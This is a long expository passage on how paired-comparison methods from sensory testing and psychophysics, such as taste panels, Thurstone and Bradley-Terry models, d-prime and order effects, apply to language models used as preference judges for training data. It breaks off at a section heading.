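# Paired-comparison methods from sensory testing, applied to AI preference judges

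## Paired comparison in taste tests and in AI training

In a paired comparison test, a judge examines two items and says which is better or which has more of some quality. Food companies run these tests to choose between recipes and to support advertising claims. Psychologists have run them since the nineteenth century to study how people perceive weights, tones and smells. In the 2020s, developers of language models adopted the procedure. They present a model with two pieces of writing, ask which is better, and use the answers to train other models.

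Answers to paired comparisons can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the items. People sometimes favour whichever drink they taste first, and many will name a favourite between two cups from the same bottle. Sensory science, the study of how people perceive and like foods and other products, has methods for measuring these errors and limiting their effects. Language models make some of the same errors, so these methods are worth examining, though a control that works on tasters may not work on a model.

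### One taste test

*Sensory analysis* (1983), an edition of the International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 5495, works through a test of two drinks. The tester pours equal quantities of both into identical vessels at the same temperature and labels each drink with a random three-digit number, 832 or 417. Thirty untrained assessors each receive both drinks. Half of them, chosen at random, get 832 first, and the other half get 417 first. The answer form has one question: which sample do you prefer? 22 assessors pick 832 and 8 pick 417. If every assessor had tossed a coin, a split of 21 to 9 or wider would come up less than one time in twenty, so the tester concludes that there is a preference for 832.

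The samples are coded and served in matching vessels because a brand name or a slightly warmer cup could decide the preference before anyone tastes anything. Serving the two orders equally often keeps any advantage of being first from favouring one drink. *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (ASTM E2263, 2012), which the American body ASTM International has since replaced or withdrawn, gives much the same instructions and adds that respondents should have no contact with one another until everyone has finished. It also advises against asking anything beyond the preference question, because a person who has just named a favourite may change later answers to fit. If a tester needs a second answer, ISO recommends giving the samples new codes and serving them again.

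Taste tests differ in how they present the two samples. *Effect of product branding, age and sex of rater* (Hunt, 1993) describes the usual consumer test as two products tasted in succession, with a short interval for a cracker or a glass of water to clear the palate. ASTM prefers to serve both samples at once and have every respondent taste in the same direction, such as left to right. Respondents can then normally taste the samples again. If the product is bulky or leaves an aftertaste, ASTM calls for serving the samples one after the other and not allowing second tastes.

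### Which is sweeter, and which do you prefer?

ISO 5495 covers two questions that look alike on the answer form. The directional question asks which sample has more of a named attribute, such as sweetness or saltiness. The preference question asks which one the assessor likes better. In the standard's example, a tester asks both questions about the same pair of drinks, using a different panel for each. Thirty qualified assessors split 18 to 12 on which drink is sweeter, short of the 21 votes needed, so the tester reports no significant difference. The untrained panel splits 22 to 8 on preference, which is significant. The figures are illustrative, but people can agree on which sample they like without there being a clear difference in the attribute the tester asked about.

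A directional question, such as which of two drinks is sweeter, can have a right answer. If the tester has added sugar to one of two otherwise identical drinks, an assessor who picks the other as sweeter is wrong. ISO accordingly lists selecting and training assessors among the uses of the test. Preferences can't be checked this way. ASTM's standard states that preference, unlike hue, is not an intrinsic attribute of a product, and that the result always depends on the population sampled. ASTM covers directional tests in a separate standard.

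The choice of tasters depends on whether the test is directional or about preference. For a directional test, ISO accepts as few as 7 experts or 20 qualified assessors. For a preference test, it asks for at least 30 untrained people and, if possible, one or several hundred. ASTM bars trained panelists from preference tests and wants current or potential consumers of the product. Its tables call for 158 respondents for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 60:40 split in the expected direction, at the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. ISO also allows testers to discuss typical samples with assessors before a directional test, but not before a preference test. Instruction makes people better at detecting sweetness, but it could also teach them what to like, which would distort the results of a preference test.

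Both questions usually come as a forced choice, in which the assessor must name one sample even when the two seem the same. ASTM tells respondents without a preference to pick at random and lets them say so in a comment. ISO's 1983 edition permits "no preference" as a third answer, but states that only forced choice rests on statistical principles. Testers who allow the third answer must either discard those replies or credit half of them to each sample. *Trends and Directions of Preference Elicitation and Assessment in Food Science* (Sipos, Galambosi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current ISO test as a forced choice with no third answer. It also lists the test's limitations, chiefly that it does not measure the size of a difference. A 22 to 8 result could come from 22 people who love one drink or from 22 who only slightly prefer it.

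### From lifted weights to roast pork

The method began in the 1850s, when the German physicist Gustav Fechner spent years lifting pairs of vessels, one slightly heavier than the other, and recording which felt heavier. He wanted to confirm Weber's law, which holds that the smallest difference a person can notice is a constant fraction of the starting weight. Fechner already knew that the order and position of the vessels affected his judgment, so he alternated which one he lifted first and swapped left and right halfway through each run. Murray (2021), in *The Creation of Scientific Psychology*, calls this counterbalancing an important step in the history of experimental design. When Fechner was in doubt, he counted the trial as half right and half wrong, much as ISO's testers may still split a "no preference" reply. Under Weber's law, the share of correct answers should have stayed the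 same as long as the ratio between the weights did, but it rose as the weights got heavier. Fechner attributed this to having left the weight of the arm out of his equations.

Fechner also had a theory of why people err. According to *Rediscovering the Past*, an article in *Psychological Science*, he was the first to explain a mental judgment with Gaussian error, the bell-shaped scatter that astronomers and surveyors knew from their instruments.

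Fechner could check judgments of weight by putting the vessels on a scale. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. He started from the fact that people are inconsistent. The same specimen seems better to the same observer on one occasion and worse on another, so two specimens that are close together will sometimes trade places. The share of occasions on which A beats B therefore indicates how far apart they are. A share near one half means they are hard to tell apart, and a share near one means they are far apart. In a companion article, *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone notes that there can be no objective criterion for whether such a judgment is correct. Preference can still be measured because his law uses proportions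 of similar judgments, whereas Weber's law needs proportions of correct ones.

Thurstone first stated his law of comparative judgment for one observer who judges every pair many times and cannot answer "equal". He then extended it to a group in which each person judges every pair once. He thought this extension was safe for practical purposes, provided the group is not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features of the specimens.

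The second classic model, the Bradley-Terry model, came more directly out of food research. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, while Bradley was working at the Virginia Agricultural Experiment Station. *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation* (Bradley, 1953) acknowledges a contract with the federal Bureau of Agricultural Economics and lists the reports the bureau received from 1950 onwards, under the title "Statistical Methods for Sensory Difference Testing". *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) traces Bradley's interest in the subject to the same work. The practical problem in Virginia was that tasters tire quickly and use scoring scales differently, some spreading their marks over the whole range and others using only a small part of it. Asking only which of two samples is better avoids the scale and keeps the number of samples in front of the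 taster small. The model turns a set of these judgments into one rating per item. It differs from Thurstone's model only in the exact shape of the scatter it assumes, and in practice the two give very similar results. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already proposed the same model for chess players in 1929.

One example in the 1952 paper used roast pork from hogs on three different diets. Two tasters compared each pair of diets five times. The first taster chose diet 1 once and diets 2 and 3 seven times each, while the second chose diet 1 seven times, diet 2 five times and diet 3 three times. The combined scores of 8, 12 and 10 suggest near indifference. As Bradley points out, the real finding was that the two tasters disagreed, which can't be seen in the totals.

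### AI judges and preference labels

An AI judge is a language model that a developer uses to decide which of two responses to a prompt is better. The prompt might be a request to explain how vaccines work, and the responses may come from one model or from two. The developer puts the prompt, both responses and an instruction to compare them into a single text, with one response in the first slot and the other in the second. The judge returns a verdict, often just a letter that stands for one of the slots, sometimes preceded by a few paragraphs of reasoning. A program then records which response won, and this record is called a preference label. Human annotators can also produce preference labels, and they produced much of the early training data, but a model works faster and costs far less.

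Developers use these labels in training in two main ways. The first is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Training adjusts the reward model until winning responses tend to score above losing ones, usually on the Bradley-Terry assumption about how the gap between two scores relates to the chance of a win. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that score highly. The second, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model itself, making the winning response more probable relative to the losing one, as measured against a fixed copy of the model. Both methods depend on the labels, and neither includes an independent check on whether a label reflects a sound verdict or an accident of the procedure.

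It is often unclear whether an AI judge faces a directional or a preference question. "Which response is better?" sounds like a preference question, but if the prompt is an arithmetic problem and only one response gets the sum right, it has a right answer, as it does with the sugared drink. For a poem or a piece of advice, it may have none. Developers also frequently want the AI judge to forecast what people would choose, a task with no close counterpart in the taste test. Such a forecast can be wrong even when the preference it predicts has no right answer. An AI judge with a page of instructions on what counts as a good response resembles ISO's trained assessor more than the untrained consumer both standards call for in a preference test. Treating its verdicts as consumer preferences skips the step of checking them against the people whose preferences matter.

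### How tasters and models differ

A taster tries the samples one after the other. The taste of the first lingers while the memory of it fades, and the senses adapt as the session goes on. A model has both responses in its context, the text it can draw on at one time, so the exact wording of the first is still available when it judges them. The two positions still differ, because most current language models process each word by drawing only on the words before it. The model can therefore use the first response when processing the second, but not the reverse.

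Tasters and models differ more sharply in their memory between trials. Nobody can make a taster forget the last cup, but a developer can give a model the same pair again in a fresh call that contains no trace of the earlier one. Separate calls also avoid the fullness and boredom that can build up in a taster. This holds only if each call contains a single comparison. If a developer puts twenty in one context, to save money or for convenience, the model judges later pairs with the earlier ones still in its context.

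A panel of thirty tasters, however, is made up of people with different palates and habits, and the statistics of the taste test rely on each of them answering independently. Thirty calls to one AI judge all go to the same model. Its verdicts may vary, because language models normally choose their words with some randomness, but a developer can reduce the randomness until nearly every call gives the same answer. In Thurstone's terms, this is the single observer with many repetitions, and no number of repetitions would expose the kind of disagreement that the second taster revealed about the pork.

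In a taste test, a three-digit code conceals the brand and identical cups keep the container from influencing the verdict, though serving order and temperature still need their own controls. Text is harder to separate from its presentation. Length, headings and a confident tone are part of both the presentation and the response itself, so a developer who removes them changes the item being tested. Developers can easily replace the names of the models that wrote the responses with neutral ones, but a recognisable style may remain.

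Finally, the two fields differ in how many verdicts they gather on each pair. A food company gathers a hundred or more on one pair and draws one conclusion, which may well be that there is no significant preference. A developer building a training set often gathers one verdict on each of many thousands of pairs and keeps them all. In ISO's sweetness example, the tester reported no difference because the thirty assessors split 18 to 12, but asking only one of them would have produced a winner.

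## Separating sensitivity from bias with a choice model

A tester needs a choice model to turn a count such as ISO's 22 to 8 into a distance between the two drinks. A choice model is a formula linking the gap between two items to the chance that one beats the other. It also helps to show whether a judge makes mistakes because the items are hard to tell apart or because the judge leans towards one answer whatever the items are.

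### Thurstone's model, step by step

Thurstone set out five versions of his law, and the simplest, Case V, is what people usually mean by "the Thurstone model". Each time a judge compares A and B, A evokes an impression, a, which is a point on the judge's internal scale. This impression varies between occasions, following a normal distribution with mean S_A and standard deviation σ. B evokes an impression, b, which varies independently of a, with mean S_B and the same σ. The judge picks A whenever a is greater than b.

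The difference between two independent normal variables is itself normal. Its mean is S_A − S_B. Variances add, so its variance is 2σ² and its standard deviation is σ√2. The chance that the difference lies above zero is therefore

P(A beats B) = Φ((S_A − S_B) / (σ√2)) = Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The quantity d', pronounced d-prime, is the gap between the items in units of σ, the judge's noise. It is the measure of sensitivity.

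A wins half the time when d' is 0, and Φ(0.707), or 76 percent of the time, when d' is 1. The win rate rises to 86 percent at a d' of 1.5, 92 percent at 2 and 98 percent at 3. Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2010), in *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*, suggest thinking of a d' of 1 as the threshold, since 76 percent is about halfway between guessing and perfect discrimination.

Inverting the formula gives d' = √2 × z(p), where p is the share of wins and z is the inverse of Φ. The 22 to 8 preference gives a d' of 0.88, and ISO's 18 to 12 split on sweetness gives 0.36. With only thirty answers each, these estimates are imprecise, and the 95 percent interval around 0.88 runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.6.

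Linander (2018), in *Analyzing Product and Individual Differences in Sensory Discrimination Testing*, applies the same formula to preferences, where d' is negative if people prefer the second item. But the noise has a different meaning here. When thirty people answer once each, σ includes differences in taste between them as well as each person's inconsistency, so a d' of 0.88 may not describe any one of them.

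### The Bradley-Terry curve

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive strength, π, and makes its chance of winning equal to its share of the total strength in the pair, π_A / (π_A + π_B). An item three times as strong as its opponent wins three times out of four. If s is the natural logarithm of π, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by π_A gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

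Only the difference between the two values matters, so adding the same constant to every item's score changes no prediction.

Noisy impressions can also produce this curve. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) includes a derivation in which each impression follows an exponential distribution with mean π, so small values are common and large ones rare. The chance that A's impression exceeds B's is then exactly π_A / (π_A + π_B). Taking logarithms keeps the larger impression larger and turns each one into s plus noise of the same shape for every item. Bradley-Terry is therefore a Thurstone model with what *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) calls double-exponential noise instead of normal noise.

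If we rescale the Bradley-Terry curve to match Thurstone's at a d' of 1, one unit of d' corresponds to about 1.15 units of s. At a d' of 0.5, Thurstone's model then predicts 63.8 percent wins and Bradley-Terry predicts 64.0 percent. At a d' of 2, they predict 92.1 and 91.0 percent. Telling such similar curves apart would take thousands of verdicts.

The two models differ more in the tails. At a d' of 4, the weaker item wins about once in 430 comparisons under Thurstone's model and about once in 100 under Bradley-Terry. This affects predictions about pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 90 percent of the time and B beats C 90 percent of the time, Thurstone's model predicts that C will beat A once in about 190 comparisons, and Bradley-Terry predicts once in 82. A developer who fits scores to labels on closely matched responses and then uses those scores to compare very unequal ones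 is relying on the part of the curve that the data constrain least.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

The distinction between sensitivity and bias comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar around the Second World War and psychologists later adopted. Wichchukit and O'Mahony explain it with a slightly rancid food. A judge tastes one sample at a time and says whether it is rancid. Calling a rancid sample rancid is a hit, and calling a fresh one rancid is a false alarm. The judge must choose how rancid a sample has to seem before calling it rancid, and this threshold is the criterion. Lowering the criterion produces more hits and more false alarms, but it doesn't change the judge's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell rancid samples from fresh ones.

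Two judges with the same tongue can thus produce different scores, and the hit rate alone won't reveal it. The remedy is to record both rates. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here c is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the two bell curves. It is zero for an unbiased judge and negative for one who says yes too readily. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy gives the example of an observer with 47 hits in 60 trials with a signal and 21 false alarms in 60 trials without one. The rates are 78 and 35 percent, so d' is 1.17 and c is −0.20, a mild bias towards yes.

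A bias toward one response can be sensible. In Landy's example, an airport baggage screener has reason to favor searching a bag, because missing a bomb is far worse than searching needlessly. Experimenters move an observer's criterion by making the payoffs unequal in this way, or by changing how often the signal occurs. People typically shift their criterion in the right direction, but by less than is optimal.

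Language models can show a large bias and real sensitivity at the same time. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports pilot work in which four commercial models judged whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. No model labelled more than 16 percent of the AI messages as AI under any of five prompts. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings put the messages in roughly the right order. Laubrock measured this with the AUC, here the chance that a random AI message gets a higher "AI" rating than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.69 and 0.90. The smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored between 0.20 and 0.34. Bias can't explain a score below 0.5, because moving the criterion treats all texts alike, so the evidence behind the ratings must have tended to favor "AI" more strongly for human messages than for AI ones.

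### Two judges with the same agreement

A judge who must choose between two items can't say yes too often, so Wichchukit and O'Mahony describe forced-choice tests as resistant to response bias. But a judge can still favour a position, and Landy notes that people in such experiments often favour the first or second interval. The equivalent for an AI judge is favouring the item in one slot.

The same bookkeeping works if one treats "the better response is in the first slot" as the signal and a verdict for the first slot as a yes. One adjustment is necessary. Swapping the responses moves the average difference between the impressions from +d' to −d', in units of σ, while the difference has a standard deviation of √2. The two curves therefore lie √2 × d' apart, and z(H) − z(F) has to be divided by √2 to recover d'. Here are two invented judges, each tested on pairs with a known better response,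 which sits in each slot equally often:

| | Right when better response is first | Right when it is second | Overall | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 76% | 76% | 76% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Judge 2 | 95% | 57% | 76% | 1.29 | −0.73 |

Judges 1 and 2 have the same agreement rate, but Judge 2 discriminates better, which its strong preference for the first slot hides. If the developer could remove only that preference, Judge 2 would be right 82 percent of the time. Judge 1 has no such bias, so it would have to discriminate better to improve.

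The tie also depends on the test being balanced. If the better response had been in the first slot 80 percent of the time, Judge 2 would have scored 87 percent and Judge 1 still 76. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) describes a similar problem with lopsided test sets, where a judge can score well by always giving the more common answer, and recommends averaging the success rates on the two classes. That average is 76 percent for both judges here. Balanced accuracy stops the mix of pairs from distorting the score, but it does not separate sensitivity from bias. It may be enough if the developer intends to use a judge exactly as it is, but d' and c are more useful for deciding what to fix.

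A judge can also lean towards or against a particular model's responses, rather than a slot. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) takes pairs in which one response came from the model Alpaca-13B. It calculates how often AI judges agree with people who preferred Alpaca's response, and how often they agree with people who preferred the other. A gap between the two rates could reveal a leaning for or against Alpaca. The procedure treats human choices as the truth, so inconsistency in those choices lowers the judge's apparent sensitivity. To measure a leaning towards a slot, *BayesJudge* (2026) adds a bias term to the choice model itself, and its estimates are close to zero for one AI judge and large for another.

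A d' value still depends on the pairs as well as the judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ran 21 AI judges on several benchmarks and calculated kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. The judges' kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench and from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Converting these results to d' would not remove the dependence on the pairs, because any judge has a small d' when the two responses are nearly equal.

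### Why sensory scientists prefer d-prime to percent correct

Food companies use many test formats besides the paired comparison, and the same two products yield very different scores in each. Bi and Kuesten (2024), in *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods*, give the percentage correct that corresponds to a d' of about 1 in several of them:

| Test | Task | Right by guessing | Right at d' ≈ 1 |
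|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample directional | Pick the stronger of two | 50% | 76% |
| Three-sample directional | Pick the strongest of three | 33% | 64% |
| Duo-trio | Pick which of two matches a reference | 50% | 58% |
| Tetrad | Sort four into two matching pairs | 33% | 49% |
| Triangle | Pick the odd one out of three | 33% | 42% |

The triangle test and the three-sample directional test can use the same three cups. In the directional test, the taster only has to find the strongest impression. In the triangle test, the taster doesn't know what kind of difference to look for and must compare how different the samples seem from one another. The two identical samples have to seem more alike than either does to the third, and noise often prevents that.

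Linander recounts Gridgeman's paradox, which once puzzled sensory scientists. People who failed to find the odd sample in a triangle test could still pick the stronger of the same two products in a directional test. In 1979 Frijters showed that the apparent contradiction came from counting "discriminators", the people who could supposedly detect the difference. When Frijters calculated d' instead, both tests gave the same value.

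Formats also differ in precision. In Bi and Kuesten's examples, each with 100 tests, the variance of d' is three times as large for the duo-trio as for the two-sample test. Reporting d' with its variance lets a company compare a duo-trio test from one laboratory with a paired test from another.

This comparability holds in theory, but Wichchukit and O'Mahony point out that lingering tastes, fading memory and contrast between samples can change d' itself, so the same tasters may have different sensitivity in different tests. Experiments are needed to show whether d' stays the same across formats for AI judges, for example between picking one of two responses and scoring each alone.

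### What fails when the assumptions are false

Case V assumes normal noise, equal variance, independent impressions and a single dimension of quality. For one observer, Thurstone made normality part of the definition of the scale by spacing the items so that the impressions would form a bell curve. This definition can still be tested, because the spacing obtained from one item should also produce bell curves for its neighbours. For a group, normality is an assumption. If half a panel loves a strong cheese and half loathes it, the distribution of impressions has two peaks, and a win rate near 50 percent makes two products look nearly equal when hardly anyone is indifferent. Milder departures from normality mostly affect the tails, where the conversion from win rate to d' becomes inaccurate first.

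Unequal variance can distort the scale without making any single result look odd. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives the general formula alongside the Bradley-Terry one. The general formula divides the gap between two items by √(σ_A² + σ_B²). In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone constructs an example with three specimens of handwriting. B's standard deviation is 1.5 times A's, and C's is 1.5 times B's. B lies one of A's standard deviations above A, and C lies one of B's standard deviations above B. Judges will prefer B to A 71 percent of the time, and C to B equally often. Case V would therefore make the two gaps equal, although the second is 1.5 times the first.

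In another of Thurstone's examples, B and C have the same average quality, but judges find C much harder to assess. B and C split their direct contests evenly, but against a weaker specimen A, B wins 90 or 95 percent of the time and C only 70 or 80. A developer who ranks two models by their win rates against the same weaker baseline could therefore rank the more variable model lower, even though the two are equal on average. Thurstone thought equal variance was a safe assumption for lifted weights but unlikely to hold for English compositions, which are closer to what AI judges read. His later paper *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* describes a criterion for deciding from the data whether Case V is adequate.

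Independence is the assumption that the impression of one item does not affect the impression of the other. Thurstone described two ways it can fail. A judge in a generous mood may overrate both items, so the errors are positively correlated and partly cancel out when the items are compared. If the correlation is 0.5, a true d' of 1 produces 84 percent wins instead of 76, and Case V overstates the gap. Contrast has the opposite effect, because a very good item makes the other look worse. An AI judge reads both responses in one context, so either effect is possible.

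The last assumption is that all the qualities of an item combine into one number, which stays the same whatever the item is compared with. Suppose a judge weighs accuracy heavily when two answers disagree on facts and style when they don't. Then there may be no single set of scores that fits all the pairs, and the judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt (2005), in *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, show how to fit richer Thurstone models, in which impressions can be correlated or depend on several underlying factors. These models need many verdicts from each judge on the same set of items, which a training set with one verdict per pair doesn't supply.

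### Language models as signal detectors

Sensory testers can estimate an observer's criterion by changing the payoffs and measuring how hits and false alarms rise or fall together. A developer might hope to do the same with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. Cacioli (2026) tested this idea in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, preregistering the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Three small models, two versions of Llama-3-8B and one of Mistral-7B, answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, or 168,000 trials in total.

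Cacioli counted correct answers as signals and wrong ones as noise. The evidence on each trial was the average log-probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, a rough measure of its confidence. Cacioli fitted a bell curve to each group, letting the widths differ. If temperature worked like a payoff, the criterion would move and the AUC would stay within 0.016 of its starting value.

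The criterion moved, but between the lowest and highest temperatures the AUC also rose by 0.07 to 0.15, even though the models became less accurate. One Llama model went from 59 percent of questions right to 34 percent. The AUC rose because a higher temperature spread out the log-probabilities, which moved right and wrong answers further apart on that scale, and not because the models had become better at recognising the truth. Changing the temperature was not equivalent to changing the payoffs, because it also changed the answers. An observer who hears about a new payoff still tastes the same sample, but a model at a new temperature may write a different answer, which makes it a different trial.

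The fits were also inconsistent with equal variance. When the variances are equal, plotting z(H) against z(F) as the criterion varies gives a line with a slope of 1. Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, so confidence varied more among right answers than among wrong ones. At temperature 1 the slopes ran from 0.54 to 0.84, compared with about 0.80 in studies of human memory.

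Cacioli's attempt to match d' across formats also failed. The models also chose among four possible answers to 2,000 of the questions, and d' from that task exceeded the estimate from confidence by 1.9 units on average. The forced choice was too easy for a precise test, since one model got 97.5 percent right. The confidence measure was also flawed because it rewarded fluency. The models usually gave their own wrong answers at least as much probability as correct answers supplied from outside, and sensitivity was near zero when Cacioli compared the two.

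None of this involved choosing the better of two texts, and the models were small. The unequal variances are a reason to test that assumption on AI judges, but they don't show that it fails there. The result about temperature carries over only in part, because the responses in front of an AI judge are fixed before it starts. If the judge returns a single letter, temperature T simply divides the difference between the model's internal scores for the two letters, z₁ − z₂:

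P(first slot) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)/T))

This is a Bradley-Terry curve whose steepness depends on the temperature, T. A difference that gives the first slot 76 percent of verdicts at temperature 1 gives it 91 percent at 0.5 and 64 percent at 2. Temperature doesn't change the point at which the two letters are equally likely, so raising it here adds noise without moving the criterion. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, temperature changes the reasoning too, and Cacioli's difficulty returns.

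Some evidence from AI judges is consistent with added noise. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of its scores for one response grew from 0.07 to 1.01, while the correlation between its average scores and the true levels stayed near 0.88. But *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that two judges' pairwise verdicts were about as unstable at a temperature of 0.1 as at 0.9, which means that much of the instability must have another source.

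Instructions may also move the criterion. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that system prompts changed a model's readiness to refuse requests more than its ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. Cacioli, however, found that telling models to be cautious barely moved the criterion and lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), Usami, Hara and colleagues gave a stricter prompt to an AI judge that could declare ties. The judge had named a winner in 26 percent of verdicts on responses that met the same requirements, and with the stricter prompt it stopped doing so. But when one response met one more requirement than the other, its success rate fell from 94 to 50 percent. The judge may have become more cautious or worse at seeing the difference, and Usami and colleagues say their data can't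 settle which.

Low temperatures also make d' hard to interpret. As T nears zero, the win rate on a pair approaches 0 or 100 percent, where the formula returns an infinite d'. Real judges don't quite reach that point. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that verdicts still varied at temperature zero, from 0.13 percent for one judge to between 5 and 10 percent for another. A developer can instead estimate d' across many pairs where the better response is known. The noise in that estimate comes mostly from differences between pairs, whereas in a taste panel it comes from tasters and their palates, so a d' of 1 means different things in the two cases.

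## Order effects in tasters and in AI judges

The invented Judge 2 lost six points of accuracy because it preferred the first slot. Real tasters and AI judges have such preferences too, and a tester can find them only by looking at the two orders separately. Hunt illustrates this with made-up figures for two colas. Pepsi is preferred by 73 percent of the people who taste it first, but by only 41 percent of those who taste Coke first. A company would report the average, 57 percent for Pepsi. But the first cola wins 73 percent of the time in one group and 59 percent in the other, or 66 percent overall. Without an order effect, it would win 50 percent of the time.

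### Direction, size and noise

A taster normally judges a pair once, so the tester learns how often the first slot wins across the panel but not what any one taster would have said in the other order. A developer can show an AI judge both orders and compare the verdicts. If the judge has to name a winner, it may pick the same response both times, the first slot both times or the second slot both times. Let f be the share of pairs on which it picks the first slot twice, and s the share on which it picks the second slot twice. Then

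position consistency = 1 − (f + s)

first-slot share of all verdicts = ½ + (f − s)/2

The sum f + s is the flip rate, and the sign of f − s shows which slot the judge favours. Suppose a judge flips on 40 percent of pairs. If every flip favours the first slot, that slot gets 70 percent of the verdicts. If the flips divide evenly between the slots, it gets 50 percent, and someone who looked only at that share would miss the flips.

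Some flips are noise. If a judge has no slot preference and picks the better response with probability p, it will pick different winners in the two orders on 2p(1 − p) of pairs. At a d' of 1, p is 76 percent, so 36 percent of pairs flip even though order has no effect. To separate noise from order effects, a developer can repeat some pairs in the same order and see how often the verdict changes. Noise alone can't push the expected flip rate above 50 percent, the rate for random guessing.

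### Chewing gum, stockings and whiskey

Hunt analysed a commercial study from 1989 in which 8,000 gum chewers aged 12 to 55 each compared two of ten gums. They chewed each gum for 12 minutes, with a six-minute break in between during which they drank a glass of mineral water. Then they answered 16 questions, beginning with which gum they liked better overall. Each gum came first equally often. Half the people got their gum in its branded wrapper and half unwrapped.

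Overall, 60.8 percent preferred the gum they had chewed first. By the formula above, f − s was about 22 points, so more than a fifth of these people would have chosen whichever gum came first. The share preferring the first gum was 63.4 percent for unwrapped gum and 58.2 percent for branded gum. Hunt had predicted this difference, reasoning that a brand name makes the choice easier. But people may also have relied on their existing opinions of the brand, in which case the branded test has less order bias but also measures taste less well.

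The size of the effect depended on the question:

| Question | Chose the first gum |
|---|---|
| Better aroma | 64.1% |
| Liked better overall | 60.8% |
| Cooled the mouth more | 60.7% |
| Stronger flavour | 55.8% |
| Softer | 54.0% |
| Sweeter | 53.8% |
| Sticks more to teeth | 44.5% |

Hunt expected order to matter more for questions about liking than for questions about sensations. This was true for softness and sweetness but not for cooling, freshness and lasting taste. After seeing the results, Hunt attributed the difference to people nearly always wanting more of those last three in a gum, whereas a gum can be too soft or too sweet.

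On stickiness, which is a fault, people named the second gum more often. If they had just been in the habit of naming the first gum, they would have named it here too. It seems more likely that they judged the first gum more favourably overall. The evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests, because 47 percent expressed no preference on this question. People also answered it after naming a favourite, which ASTM advises against.

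The older studies Hunt reviews mostly found an advantage for the first product. Berdy pooled six tests of cakes and breakfast cereal in 1969 and found that two-thirds of people chose the one they tried first. Greenberg tested two kinds of matzo in 1963 and found no overall winner, but each kind won among the people who had tasted it first. In a 1958 study, Greenberg had 516 women wear out one pair of stockings and then another. They rated the first pair higher on most qualities, but order made no difference to which pair they said they would rather buy.

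In 1972, Penny, Hunt and Twyman (a different Hunt) looked at a much larger set of 463 tests. The first product led by at least two percentage points in 145, the second led in 165, and neither did in 153. This near-even split seems to come from adding together two opposite leans. In the 247 food tests, the second product led in 115 and the first in only 60. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 216 tests of household products and toiletries, where the first product led in 85 and the second in 50. Both imbalances are larger than chance would readily produce if the tests were independent. Penny and colleagues didn't report how many people took part in each test, so the size of either lean is hard to judge.

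Mitchell's 1956 whiskey experiments give the most direct evidence on when order matters. The first experiment used four pairs, ranging from two pours of the same whiskey to two very different whiskeys. The advantage of the first glass was highly significant for the identical pair, shrank as the whiskeys became more different, and was no longer significant for the most different pair. In the second experiment, half the tasters drank another whiskey before the test pair, and the order effect disappeared in that group.

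In 1969, Day found no order effect in 15 tests covering every pairing of six foods chosen to differ widely. Day suggested a general rule that people who can't tell two products apart choose by other cues, such as the novelty of the first one. A follow-up with 85 people per test found no order effect for two obviously different products, and an apparent but statistically nonsignificant one for two samples of the same product. These results only weakly support Day's rule, because 85 people are too few to detect anything but a large effect.

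### The time-order error

Psychologists call the same problem the time-order error, a systematic error in comparing two stimuli presented in sequence. Fechner encountered it when comparing weights by lifting them. Its direction varies, as it does in taste tests. Hunt cites Allan (1984), whose listeners tended to judge the first of two brief tones as longer. Jamieson and Petrusic (1976) found a bias towards judging the second tone as longer, which reversed when they lengthened the pause between the tones and disappeared when they told listeners whether each answer was right.

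The classic explanation, which Wolfgang Köhler put forward in the 1920s, is that the memory of the first stimulus fades, so the second seems stronger. If so, a longer pause should increase the bias toward the second, but Jamieson and Petrusic saw the reverse. Åke Hellström later proposed that people give the two stimuli unequal weight and blend each one with an average of recent stimuli. The direction of the bias then depends on whether the stimuli lie above or below that average, which would help explain why results vary so much. People may also have a habit of answering "second" or "first" when in doubt. The effect of feedback fits this explanation, because people who learn that they are wrong can correct a habit.

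These are errors in judging loudness, duration or weight, where the experimenter knows the right answer. A preference also depends on whether the taster likes what they perceive. If the second whiskey seems stronger, one taster may like it more for that and another less, so the same sensory error could favour either position.

### What happens when a developer swaps the responses

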